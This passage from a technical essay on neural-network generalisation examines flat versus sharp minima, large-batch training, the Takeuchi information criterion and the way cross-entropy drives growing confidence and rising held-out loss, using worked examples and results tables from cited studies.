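A large gradient is not harmful in itself. The steep wall point with E_g = 0.045 has a gradient of 2, yet its held-out error is lower than at the floor of the same valley, where the gradient is zero. Held-out error rises because of the term ½λΔ², which is the same everywhere in a valley and equals 0.125 in the steep one and 0.00125 in the gentle one. The gradient then adds or subtracts gΔ, which is 0.1 on the steep walls and 0.01 on the gentle ones. If the low-error, high-gradient points of 2019 lay on the walls of steep valleys, their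 held-out errors should have been high on average and varied widely, with some lower than at the floor. On Diabetes, from the wide start, points with the same training error did have very different held-out errors, though noisy data could also produce this pattern. On Heart, the best points lay next to the high-gradient ones.

The size of the shift matters as much as the steepness. With Δ = 0.01 instead of 0.05, the held-out error is 0.005 at the steep floor and 0.018 and 0.022 at the two gentle wall points, so ranking the points by training error again agrees with ranking them by held-out error.

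In a symmetric valley, the minimum still has the lowest expected held-out error when the shift is equally likely to go either way, because the middle term averages to zero. This changes if one wall is steeper than the other, and He and colleagues found such directions in all the networks they trained. Suppose the curvature is 100 to the left of the minimum and 1 to the right, and the shift is 0.05 to either side with equal probability. At the minimum, the expected held-out error is 0.063. At a point 0.05 up the gentle side it is 0.0025, though the training error there is 0.00125 instead of 0. He and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and they show that averaging the weights along the path of training tends to give a point on the gentle side. On CIFAR-100, a 164-layer network with averaged weights classified 97.48% of the training images and 80.69% of the test images correctly.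 When they continued ordinary training from those weights, training accuracy rose to 99.12% and test accuracy fell to 76.56%. On two other networks, averaging improved test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Counting bits: Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) arrives at a preference for gentle valleys without the shift argument, by counting the bits needed to write the weights down. It defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Around a solution, it draws a box that marks how far each weight may move before the network's outputs change by more than a small tolerance. To describe a weight, we repeatedly halve the range of possible values, writing a 1 or a 0 for the half that contains it, until the remaining interval lies inside the box.

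The two parabolas show how much this saves. If an error of up to 0.02 is tolerable, the weight in the steep valley may move by 0.02 either way and the weight in the gentle valley by 0.2. (This tolerance is on the error, which is simpler to compute than Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's tolerance on the outputs.) Narrowing a range of −10 to 10 to these intervals takes nine or ten halvings for the steep valley and six or seven for the gentle one. For a whole network, the number of bits is minus the logarithm of the volume of the box, up to a constant.

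The link to new data comes from the minimum description length principle, which holds that models that take fewer bits to describe generalise better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge that this is an assumption about the world. They note that if every possible target function were equally likely, no algorithm could expect to do better than one that merely reduces the training error, but they think real problems tend to have simple solutions.

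Their algorithm, flat minimum search, adds a penalty for small boxes to the squared error. In the first test, networks learned from 200 noisy examples to decide whether a point's x-coordinate was positive. Because of the noise, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 9.27% of the time. In ten pairs of networks, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit on 120,000 test points, and flat minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The ordinary networks kept adjusting their weights to fit the outliers. Flat minimum search also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the wider minimum or the smaller network, though in their theory the two are much the same.

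The other three main tests were attempts to predict the German share index. Flat minimum search had the best average score each time, on a measure that weights each right or wrong call by the size of the price change. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.1 to 8.3 points. However, its squared error on the held-out data was higher in all three tests than that of weight decay, a standard method that penalises large weights, and in the first test it was the highest of the five methods. The paper calls squared error irrelevant to the task and explains that the networks made few mistakes but made them with large outputs.

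### Large batches: Keskar and colleagues, 2016

Most of the later interest in sharpness goes back to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate and are easier to spread over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, five times each from random starts, until the cross-entropy stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

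Their measure of sharpness is a practical substitute for the largest eigenvalue. They let each weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), search for the highest training loss within that box, and express the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. A value of 205 means the loss rose from near zero to about 2. Each cell gives the small-batch figure, then the large-batch figure.

| Network and data | Held-out accuracy, % | Sharpness |
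|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03 / 97.81 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02 / 59.45 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 29.9 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 12.8 / 422 |

The large-batch solutions were between 9 and 220 times sharper and were less accurate on all six. Keskar and colleagues explain the lower accuracy by description length, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had. They attribute the sharpness to large batches having too little of the noise that pushes the weights out of steep valleys in small-batch training. To support this, they started large-batch runs from weights that small-batch training had reached. Starting after only a few passes through the data made no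 difference, but after enough passes the large-batch runs also ended at flat, accurate solutions.

Unlike the plus-and-circle network, these networks did not reach a peak in held-out accuracy and then get worse, so stopping training earlier would not have closed the gap. Around the sharp solutions, the loss rose quickly in only about 5% of the directions and hardly at all in most others.

An experiment in the appendix fits the theory less well, because sharp solutions reached competitive accuracy. When the training images were rotated, shifted and mirrored, the large-batch networks came within two percentage points of the small-batch networks' accuracy on two of the four image tasks and beat them on the other two. The large-batch solutions still had sharpness values between 104 and 469. The paper does not give the sharpness of the small-batch networks trained on the altered images, so the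 comparison is incomplete.

Batch size also changes how many steps the training takes. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes about 195 steps with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced the accuracy gap to this shortage of weight updates and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. It also describes training on the ImageNet photographs with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy. A paper by He and colleagues questions whether the valleys differ. They trained a network with batches of 128 and then continued with batches of 32. Test accuracy rose and training accuracy fell, but there was no bump in the loss between the two solutions, so both seemed to lie in one lopsided valley. The 2016 sharpness measurements are still valid, but networks trained with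 large batches do not have to generalise badly.

### The argument in 2026

Researchers still use both lines of reasoning. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) cites the 1997 and 2016 papers and lists the shape of a minimum among the strongest predictors of test performance. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) restates the idea by saying that noisy training favours solutions with very many other low-loss solutions around them. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* calls flatness one of the most common hypotheses for why networks generalise, but notes that sharpness often rises during training. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) gives the same history and includes the objection that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing any prediction.

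*ZENITH* (Saha, 2026) uses the shift argument to explain why a new method for adjusting the learning rate works. The explanation starts from the fact that the learning rate limits how steep a valley training can settle in. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the weights stay only where λ is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20. In the steep valley of the table, each step would multiply the distance by −9 and the weight would leave the valley, while in the gentle one each step would shrink the distance by a tenth.

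The second step is the calculation for the valley floor, extended to many weights. Saha models the test loss at the training minimum as the training loss a short vector Δθ away, which gives

generalisation gap ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖²

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For the steep valley and a shift of 0.05 this is again 0.125. But it is an upper limit, which the gap reaches only if the shift points in the steepest direction. Take a valley over 35 weights with one curvature of 100 and 34 curvatures of 1. A shift of length 0.05 in a random direction costs 0.0048 on average, about 26 times less than the limit. Since Keskar and colleagues found steep walls in only a small share of directions, the direction of the shift could matter as much as its length.

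In Saha's CIFAR-10 experiments, two competing methods ended in sharper minima than ZENITH and, as expected, had lower test accuracy (85.3% and 87.7%, against 92.4%). Saha adds that the more accurate methods also reached lower training loss, so a better fit to the training data may explain part of the difference.

Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, starting from the intuition that the validation landscape is a randomly perturbed copy of the training landscape. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers, the methods that turn gradients into weight updates, and measured sharpness and the gap between training and validation accuracy at the end of 64 runs for each. With a fixed learning rate, sharpness and the gap were correlated within each optimiser. The correlations were between 0.45 and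 0.69 for a version of sharpness that corrects for the scale of the weights, so sharpness accounted for roughly 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap. The relationship did not hold across optimisers, since Muon, a recent one, had less than half the sharpness of the other two without a comparably smaller gap. The correlation was also absent when the learning rate decreased over training, which gave every optimiser better accuracy.

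The shift argument works only if the mismatch between the training data and the true distribution moves the minimum about as far in a steep valley as in a gentle one. The table above assumes this by using a shift of 0.05 for both valleys. If the shift were instead 0.005 in the steep valley and 0.05 in the gentle one, both floors would have a held-out error of 0.00125, despite the hundredfold difference in curvature. Keskar and colleagues measured curvature but not the shift, and Saha takes the shift as given. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020) consider estimates of the generalisation gap from curvature alone "bound to fail", because curvature does not capture the size or direction of this mismatch.

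## Curvature against gradient noise: a formula tested on small networks

The shift arises because the training set is a limited sample, so one can calculate its likely size instead of assuming it. That size depends on the number of training examples, how much their gradients differ and how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. In 1976 the statistician Kei Takeuchi combined these in a formula for the generalisation gap, the Takeuchi information criterion. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues tested it on neural networks in *Information matrices and generalization* (2019), an early version of their 2020 paper on noise and curvature.

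### How far the training minimum moves

Let w* be the weights with the lowest error over the whole population of examples, and ŵ the weights with the lowest error on a training set of N examples. At w*, the gradient averaged over the population is zero, but single examples still have gradients, which point in different directions. The matrix C is the population average of each example's gradient multiplied by its transpose. Along a single direction, C reduces to a number c, the average squared slope. Unlike the gradient magnitude in the loss-gradient clouds, c is not zero at the minimum.

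A training set averages N of these gradients. The average, ḡ, is usually not quite zero, and its covariance is C/N. Near w*, the gradient of the training error at weights w is roughly ḡ + H(w − w*). It must be zero at ŵ, which gives

ŵ − w* = −H⁻¹ḡ

The shift is the gradient's sampling error multiplied by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, which divides the error by the curvature in each direction. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) gives the resulting spread of ŵ around w* as H⁻¹CH⁻¹/N.

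The held-out error at ŵ is higher than at w* by ½(ŵ − w*)ᵀH(ŵ − w*), which equals ½ḡᵀH⁻¹ḡ. The training error is lower at ŵ than at w* by the same amount, because the training valley is roughly the same parabola with its floor at ŵ. The gap contains both halves. Averaged over possible training sets, and with Tr standing for the trace,

expected generalisation gap = Tr(H⁻¹C) / N

expected excess held-out error = Tr(H⁻¹C) / 2N

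Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) derive the same two halves in an appendix to *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*.

The derivation assumes that N is large enough for ŵ to land close to w*, where the parabola is a good approximation. It also assumes that there is only one minimum and that the error curves upwards in every direction around it, since H otherwise has no inverse. Statisticians call a model with such a minimum regular. Training must also have reached the minimum. H and C are averages over the true distribution at w*, not over the training set at ŵ.

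### A steep and a gentle direction with 100 examples

When H and C have the same axes, the trace is a sum of c/λ over the directions, and each direction adds c/(2λN) to the held-out error. The typical shift along it is √(c/N)/λ. With N = 100 and the two curvatures from the hand-computed valleys, the result depends entirely on how noisy each direction is:

| Noise | Shift, λ = 100 | Shift, λ = 1 | Excess error, λ = 100 | Excess error, λ = 1 |
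|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| c = λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| c = λ² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

If the noise is the same in both directions (c = 1), the steep direction adds a hundred times less held-out error, because the minimum hardly shifts along it from sample to sample. If the noise is proportional to the curvature (c = λ), the shift is ten times smaller in the steep direction, but each unit of shift raises the error more, and the two effects cancel. Only with c = λ² is the steep direction worse, by a factor of 100.

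The fixed-shift argument is the special case of the formula in which the noise grows as the square of the curvature, c = λ², so the shift is the same in both directions. With N = 400 the shift is 0.05 and the excess errors are 0.125 and 0.00125, the same as the held-out errors computed earlier on the floors of the two valleys.

Sharpness raises held-out error only where noise grows faster than curvature. If c rises 50-fold while λ rises 100-fold, the steeper direction generalises better. A nearly flat direction can also have a large excess error. With λ = 0.01 and c = 1, the formula gives an excess of 0.5, the same as the worst steep direction in the table. But it also gives a shift of 10, and few neural networks have an error that stays parabolic over that distance.

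The excess error in every row falls in proportion to 1/N. The steep direction with c = λ² needs 10,000 examples to reach the excess error that the gentle direction has with 100.

The ratio c/λ also avoids a problem with sharpness, which changes when a weight is measured in different units. The change of units multiplies the weight's curvature and gradient noise by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

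### Where the noise comes from

c need not follow any of these patterns, but c = λ is a natural reference point for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Take a single sigmoid output o with one weight and one input x. The slope for one example is (o − t)x and the curvature is o(1 − o)x². If the network's probabilities are right, a fraction o of the examples with that input belong to class 1, so the average of (o − t)² is o(1 − o) and c equals λ. Larger inputs increase both by the same factor.

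When this holds in every direction, H⁻¹C is the identity matrix and its trace is d, the number of weights. The expected gap is then d/N, as in the older Akaike information criterion. For the Iris network, this gap is 35/120, or 0.29, however sharp the minimum is.

The equality depends on the loss as well as the data. Thomas and colleagues use the example of estimating an average by minimising squared error. The curvature is 1 however scattered the numbers are, while C is their variance. Dividing the loss by the variance makes the two equal without changing the estimate. Similarly, multiplying a loss by 100 raises λ by a factor of 100 and c by a factor of 10,000. This is the c = λ² pattern, but the hundredfold rise in error here is just a change of scale.

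### Why training data give the wrong noise

H and C have to come from the true distribution. Calculating them on the training set fails for networks that fit their training data closely, because each example's gradient is proportional to o − t, which is then close to zero.

Suppose a network with one sigmoid output gives the right class a probability of 0.99 on every training example. The average of (o − t)² is 0.0001 and the average of o(1 − o) is 0.0099, so the ratio of noise to curvature is about 0.01. Now suppose it is just as confident on new examples but wrong one time in 20. The average of o(1 − o) is still 0.0099, but the average of (o − t)² rises to 0.049 because each mistake contributes 0.98. The ratio is now about 5, roughly 500 times the estimate from the training set.

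Shoham and colleagues prove more generally that if a network gives every training example's true class a probability of at least 1 − ε, the ratio of squared error to uncertainty on the training set is at most 2ε. The ratio goes to zero as the network overfits, but on new data it grows without limit if the network makes confident mistakes. A criterion computed on training data therefore gives a gap near zero when the actual gap is large.

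The 2019 version of the study by Thomas and colleagues shows this. The criterion correlated somewhat with the gap when computed on the training set, but underestimated it. The worst cases were mostly networks trained on MNIST or on small subsets of the other two datasets. The criterion was an excellent estimator when computed on the test set.

This limits the formula's practical use, since anyone with enough held-out data to estimate H and C can measure the held-out error directly. The formula is more useful for explaining a gap than for predicting one. *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) presents a tool for monitoring training that includes an estimate of the criterion, calculated on the current mini-batch. Because those batches come from the training set, the estimate should fall towards zero as the network fits its data, whatever happens to the held-out error.

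### Tests on networks with a few thousand weights

Thomas and colleagues kept their networks small enough to compute H exactly. They shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to 7 × 7 grey pixels. They used a linear classifier, networks with one and two hidden layers, and two small convolutional networks. The linear classifier has 500 weights, counting biases, and the network with one hidden layer of 70 units has 4,210. Naganuma and colleagues say the networks in this study have at most a few hundred parameters, which is too low. Combining these networks and datasets with three learning rates, two batch sizes and training sets of 5,000 to 50,000 images gave 450 combinations, each trained for 750,000 steps.

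Even in networks this small, most eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero, and dividing by them would produce terms that swamp the rest. Eigenvalues below a thousandth of the largest were therefore discarded and the rest inverted. A lower threshold sometimes gave very noisy estimates, and a higher one gave values that were far too small. The threshold is a judgement call, and it removes the nearly flat directions, which can add very large terms to the formula.

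In the scatter plots, the criterion closely follows the generalisation gap across architectures, datasets and training settings. The trace of the Hessian is much more weakly related to the gap, even though it was computed on the same test data.

A smaller experiment compared the Takeuchi criterion with the Akaike formula, d/N, and with "sensitivity", which measures how much the loss changes when the input does. The authors trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 SVHN images and varied the number of hidden units from 8 to 100, which raises the number of weights from 490 to 6,010. Under the Akaike formula, the gap would grow twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3.0. The Takeuchi criterion matched the measured gap more closely than either alternative. The same was true when the authors kept 70 hidden units and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. They object to sensitivity because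 it treats all changes to the input as equally likely, whereas real images may vary in only a few directions.

On the test data, C and H also had nearly the same shape. After the first steps of training, their cosine similarity was very high, but C was larger by some factor α. This is the middle row of the table, with c = αλ. In such a network, a steep direction adds as much to the gap as a gentle one, so the gap depends on α and on how many directions have noticeable curvature. Thomas and colleagues used this to replace the full criterion with Tr(C)/Tr(F), a ratio that takes less compute. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, a close stand-in for the Hessian. The ratio worked best when the gap was large and tended to overestimate small gaps.

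*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) gives another explanation of why the ratio works. With only ten classes, the few large eigenvalues contribute little to the traces, which come mostly from the many small ones. For multi-class logistic regression, a simpler model, the paper proves that these small eigenvalues grow with the share of misclassified examples. On test data, the ratio may therefore measure the network's mistakes more than the shape of the loss around the minimum.

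Shoham and colleagues point out that the ratio gives α but leaves out the number of directions. They count directions with a "soft rank", in which a direction with curvature λ contributes λ/(λ + κ), where κ is the weight decay strength. With κ = 0.01, a curvature of 100 counts as 0.9999 of a direction, a curvature of 1 as 0.99 and a curvature of 0.0001 as 0.01. The steep and gentle valleys are almost equal by this measure.

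They tested it with three architectures like those of Thomas and colleagues, on the same three datasets. They computed each measure from the training data alone and compared it with the gap using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The soft rank scored 0.84, so it ordered about 92% of pairs correctly. The trace scored 0.28, and the largest eigenvalue scored 0.08, barely better than chance. The correlations weakened as overfitting increased, especially for the soft rank, as one would expect if α then varies a lot and can't be inferred from the training set.

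In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), sharper networks even tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.78 between the largest eigenvalue and the gap. The formula allows this if noise grows more slowly than curvature from one network to the next, but the correlations alone cannot show that this was the cause.

### More than 5,000 networks

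Naganuma and colleagues published the largest test so far in February 2026. Their paper revises a manuscript submitted to a 2022 conference, so the networks are old by current standards. They trained more than 5,000 networks, covering 12 architectures and four datasets: MNIST, TinyMNIST (a shrunken version), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They calculated the exact criterion only for the smallest networks, which have at most 720 weights. For ResNet-8, a small image classifier, the exact calculation would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory, so they used approximations such as the trace ratio.

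Their theory concerns networks so wide that each weight hardly moves during training. The outputs then change almost linearly with the weights, which is known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Gradient descent from a given start has a single end point in this regime, and they argue that this restores the conditions a regular model needs. They use the number of weights per training example, d/N, as a rough indicator of how close a network is to this regime.

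The table shows the rank correlation between the trace ratio and the gap, for networks that share an architecture and dataset but differ in settings such as the learning rate. "Linear" networks have several layers but no activation functions. Skip connections let a signal bypass a layer.

| Network | Data | Weights per example | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 |
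| Three layers | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Three layers, linear | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Three layers, linear, skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Six layers | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| Small convolutional | MNIST | 269 | 0.92 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

For the ordinary networks with few weights per example, the correlation was negative, partly because of the approximation. When the Fisher matrix was inverted in full, the correlation was 0.53 for the two-layer network but still −0.62 for the three-layer network. The traces of H, F and C taken separately did not correlate with the gap, even for the larger networks.

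This result is odd because the derivation assumes many examples per weight, yet the networks closest to that condition did worst. One likely reason is that they had almost no gap to explain. At 0.02 weights per example, the Akaike formula gives a gap of about 0.02, and random variation in the measured errors could hide differences that small. The test also uses the absolute value of the gap, which makes slightly negative gaps positive.

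Two experiments tested the role of d/N by varying it. Widening a three-layer network with skip connections from 0.02 to 13.9 weights per example raised the rank correlation from −0.19 to 0.83. Training the three-layer linear network on only 5% of the data raised its d/N from 0.02 to 0.36 and its correlation from 0.28 to 0.81. Both results fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation, because both changes make overfitting easier.

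The paper notes that a large d/N is necessary but not sufficient for nearly linear behaviour, and it leaves direct measurements for later work. Its experiments also omit data augmentation and batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use. Nakai and colleagues (2026) later compared over 40 measures across 10,000 training configurations and found none that was reliable everywhere. Measures based on information criteria often had negligible predictive power when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, but could be highly predictive when it did not.

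### The classifiers of 2019

The networks that Bosman and colleagues sampled fall between the two situations in which the formula has support:

| Problem | Weights | Training examples | Weights per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 81 | 614 | 0.13 |
| Iris | 35 | 120 | 0.29 |
| Heart | 341 | 736 | 0.46 |
| Cancer | 321 | 559 | 0.57 |
| Glass | 150 | 171 | 0.88 |

These networks have between one and eight examples per weight, so N is not large enough to trust the derivation. They are also not nearly linear, since they have only 4 to 10 hidden units and the walks moved their weights a long way. The most similar networks in the 2026 study are the small TinyMNIST networks with negative correlations. The formula is still a guide to what to look for in the 2019 data, but its value for any particular dot would be unreliable.

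The formula also needs a finite ŵ, which does not exist under cross-entropy when the network can fit every training example. This problem could affect Iris and Cancer, where some walks classified every training example correctly, but probably not Diabetes.

### Minima with flat directions

Even with unlimited data, the minimum of a small network may not be regular. If a hidden unit in the Iris network has three output weights of zero, its five input weights can take any value without changing a prediction. Weights can also change without affecting predictions if two hidden units are identical, because output weight can be shifted from one to the other. The Hessian has zero eigenvalues at these points, which statisticians call singular.

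A model with two weights, a and b, and output a·b·x shows how the formula can fail. Suppose the target is zero plus random noise of variance 1, x also has variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Only the product ab affects the output, so the model has one adjustable number and its expected gap is 1/N, whereas counting weights gives 2/N. At the minimum a = 0, b = 3, the curvature and the gradient noise are both 9 along a and both zero along b. The formula therefore contains 1 + 0/0, and discarding the flat direction gives the right answer. At the minimum a = 0, b = 0, the curvature H and the noise C are zero in every direction, so the formula gives no estimate. The model makes the same predictions at every minimum, but the formula works at some and not at others.

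Cutting off small eigenvalues, as Thomas and colleagues did, handles flat directions that stay flat, but not places like a = b = 0, where the set of minima crosses itself. There, the best weights for random training sets do not follow a bell curve around a single point, so dividing by N and the curvature no longer describes their spread. Naganuma and colleagues name an alternative for singular models, Sumio Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion. It requires sampling many weight settings in proportion to how well they explain the data, which takes too much computation for large networks but should be feasible with 35 weights.

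The small amount of held-out data would be the harder obstacle on Iris. C is a 35 × 35 matrix, and an estimate from 30 held-out flowers has at least five zero eigenvalues even if the true C has none. A few flowers could also determine the other eigenvalues. In the example with outputs of 0.99, one confidently misclassified example contributes as much to the average of (o − t)² as 9,801 correctly classified ones.

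## Cross-entropy and squared error: growing confidence and rising held-out loss

Confident mistakes probably also largely explain why, in the 2019 study, low-error points with a large gradient did worse under cross-entropy than under squared error. The loss function determines both the gradients that update the weights during training and the penalty for a wrong answer on held-out data.

### Slopes at the output

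Let x be the total input to a sigmoid output unit, so that o = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of the error with respect to x affects every weight, because the chain rule multiplies it by the change in x that the weight causes. For squared error, (t − o)², the slope includes the sigmoid's own slope, o(1 − o):

slope = 2(o − t) · o(1 − o)

For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to o is (o − t)/(o(1 − o)). The denominator cancels the sigmoid's slope:

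slope = o − t

Here are both slopes for a target of 1:

| Output o | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.018 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0002 |

At the same weights, the cross-entropy slope for an example is always at least twice the squared-error slope, because the squared-error slope is the cross-entropy slope multiplied by 2o(1 − o), which is never more than ½. The ratio between them grows as o approaches 0 or 1. If the network outputs 0.001 for a training example whose target is 1, the cross-entropy slope is about 500 times as large. Squared error has almost no slope there, so training can get stuck.

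Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a small problem. The inputs were strings of ten bits, and the network had to tell strings with two separate blocks of 1s from strings with three. There were 792 such strings, and 100 of them formed the training set. Each of the ten hidden units saw p neighbouring bits. The table shows the runs that learned the training set, with squared error first and cross-entropy second:

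| p | Passes through the training set | New strings answered correctly, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 339 / 84 | 100 / 100 |
| 4 | 2,077 / 269 | 90 / 81 |
| 6 | 2,147 / 189 | 68 / 68 |

Cross-entropy learned up to eleven times faster than squared error but did no better on new strings. Solla and colleagues estimated, by sampling random weights, that its gradient was about one and a half times as large on average. They also proved that its surface is steeper close to a minimum. Cross-entropy needed half the step size because larger steps made the error oscillate, which Solla and colleagues took as a sign of narrower global minima. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds the same kind of extra factor, p(1 − p), in the equations for squared error with softmax outputs, which also implies slower learning.

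Bosman and colleagues suggest that the stronger gradients of cross-entropy promote overfitting. That may be true of ordinary gradient descent, but their walks used only the sign of each slope, so a steeper slope did not make a walk move faster. A loss-gradient cloud also compares points with the same error, not the same weights. At equal low error, squared error has the larger slope. For a single example with an error of 0.01, the output is 0.990 under cross-entropy and 0.9 under squared error, and the slopes are 0.010 and 0.018. The formulas for the slopes therefore can't explain the 2019 clouds on their own.

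### Weights that grow without limit

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights is enough to keep lowering the training error. For example, doubling the output unit's weights and bias doubles its total input x for every example, which moves every output closer to its target without changing any classification.

Soudry and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers when a flat boundary can separate the training data. Some direction in weight space then separates the data, and the error falls along that direction from every point, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate still brings the error towards zero, but only as the length of the weight vector grows without limit.

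This growth is slow. For one example with target 1, the cross-entropy slope is about e^(−x) once x is large, so x grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t, and the error falls like 1/t. The general result is

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly

where ŵ points in the direction of the separating boundary with the largest margin, that is, the largest distance to the nearest training points. Those points win because each example's slope shrinks exponentially with its margin. At a scale of 10, a point with margin 1 has 22,000 times the slope of a point with margin 2. The direction approaches ŵ only at a rate of about 1/log t. The classifier can therefore keep improving long after the training error is negligible.

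Squared error on sigmoid outputs also has its minimum at infinity, but its slope is about 2e^(−2x), so x grows half as fast. Starting from x = 0 with a learning rate of 1 and a single example, x reaches about 9.2 after 10,000 steps with cross-entropy and about 5.3 with squared error.

*No Free Efficiency* cites an extension of this theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Networks with sigmoid hidden units lack this property, but the Iris network can still raise its confidence by scaling up the 15 weights of its output layer.

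### Twenty held-out points

Growing weights are harmless on data that the network classifies correctly. To see what happens otherwise, take 20 held-out points, 19 with margin +1 and one with margin −1, where a negative margin means a wrong answer. Every training point has margin +1. Multiplying all the outputs by s gives a mean held-out cross-entropy of

log(1 + e^(−s)) + s/20

The first term is the training error. The second comes entirely from the misclassified point.

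| Scale s | Confidence | Training cross-entropy | Held-out cross-entropy | Held-out squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 0.095 |
| 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.257 | 0.0494 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.500 | 0.0500 |

Accuracy is 95% in every row. Held-out cross-entropy is lowest at s = 2.94, where the network's confidence equals its accuracy. As s increases further, training cross-entropy keeps falling while held-out cross-entropy rises by about 0.05 per unit of s, without limit. Held-out squared error is also lowest at s = 2.94, but it then rises by only 5%, because the squared error on an example can't exceed 1 when the output is between 0 and 1.

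The same arithmetic can produce the tenfold gap on Iris without a steep valley. If the classifier gets 28 of 30 held-out flowers right and s is 3.6, the training cross-entropy is 0.027 and the held-out cross-entropy is 0.27. This calculation treats Iris as a two-class problem, so it only shows that two misclassified flowers are enough to produce a gap of that size.

*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) separates the two effects for networks in general by splitting changes in the cross-entropy gap into a part due to the direction of the outputs, which determines the predictions, and a part due to their scale. On a misclassified example, the true class's output falls short of the largest output. If only the scale grows, the gap eventually widens in proportion to the difference between the average shortfall on held-out examples and on training examples. In the example above,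 the shortfall averages 0.05 on the held-out points and zero on the training points. The accuracy gap depends only on direction, so the paper uses it as its main target.

Soudry and colleagues show that this happens in actual training. If the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out cross-entropy grows at least as fast as log t. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation:

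| Pass | Norm of last-layer weights | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 89.6 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 88.9 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 90.9 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 91.1 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 91.1 |

The held-out error more than doubled while accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points. The theory doesn't strictly cover a deep network when all its layers are being trained, but the weights, the training error and the held-out error all changed as the theory predicts.

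### Which examples raise the average

*Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks* (Venter, Theunissen and Davel, 2021) examines the held-out loss of individual examples in small fully connected ReLU networks, trained with cross-entropy and, as far as possible, without weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. The first 95 networks had one hidden layer of 7 to 2,000 units and were trained on 5,000 MNIST digits until they classified every one correctly. Another 80 networks, with one, three or ten hidden layers, were trained for 150 epochs on MNIST or FMNIST, a harder set of clothing images, using various batch sizes and two optimisers.

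In the first set, after held-out error reached its minimum, both error and accuracy got worse in the narrowest networks, as in ordinary overfitting. In the wider networks, error and accuracy tended to rise together. Across the two sets, this joint rise was more common with larger networks, smaller training sets and the harder dataset.

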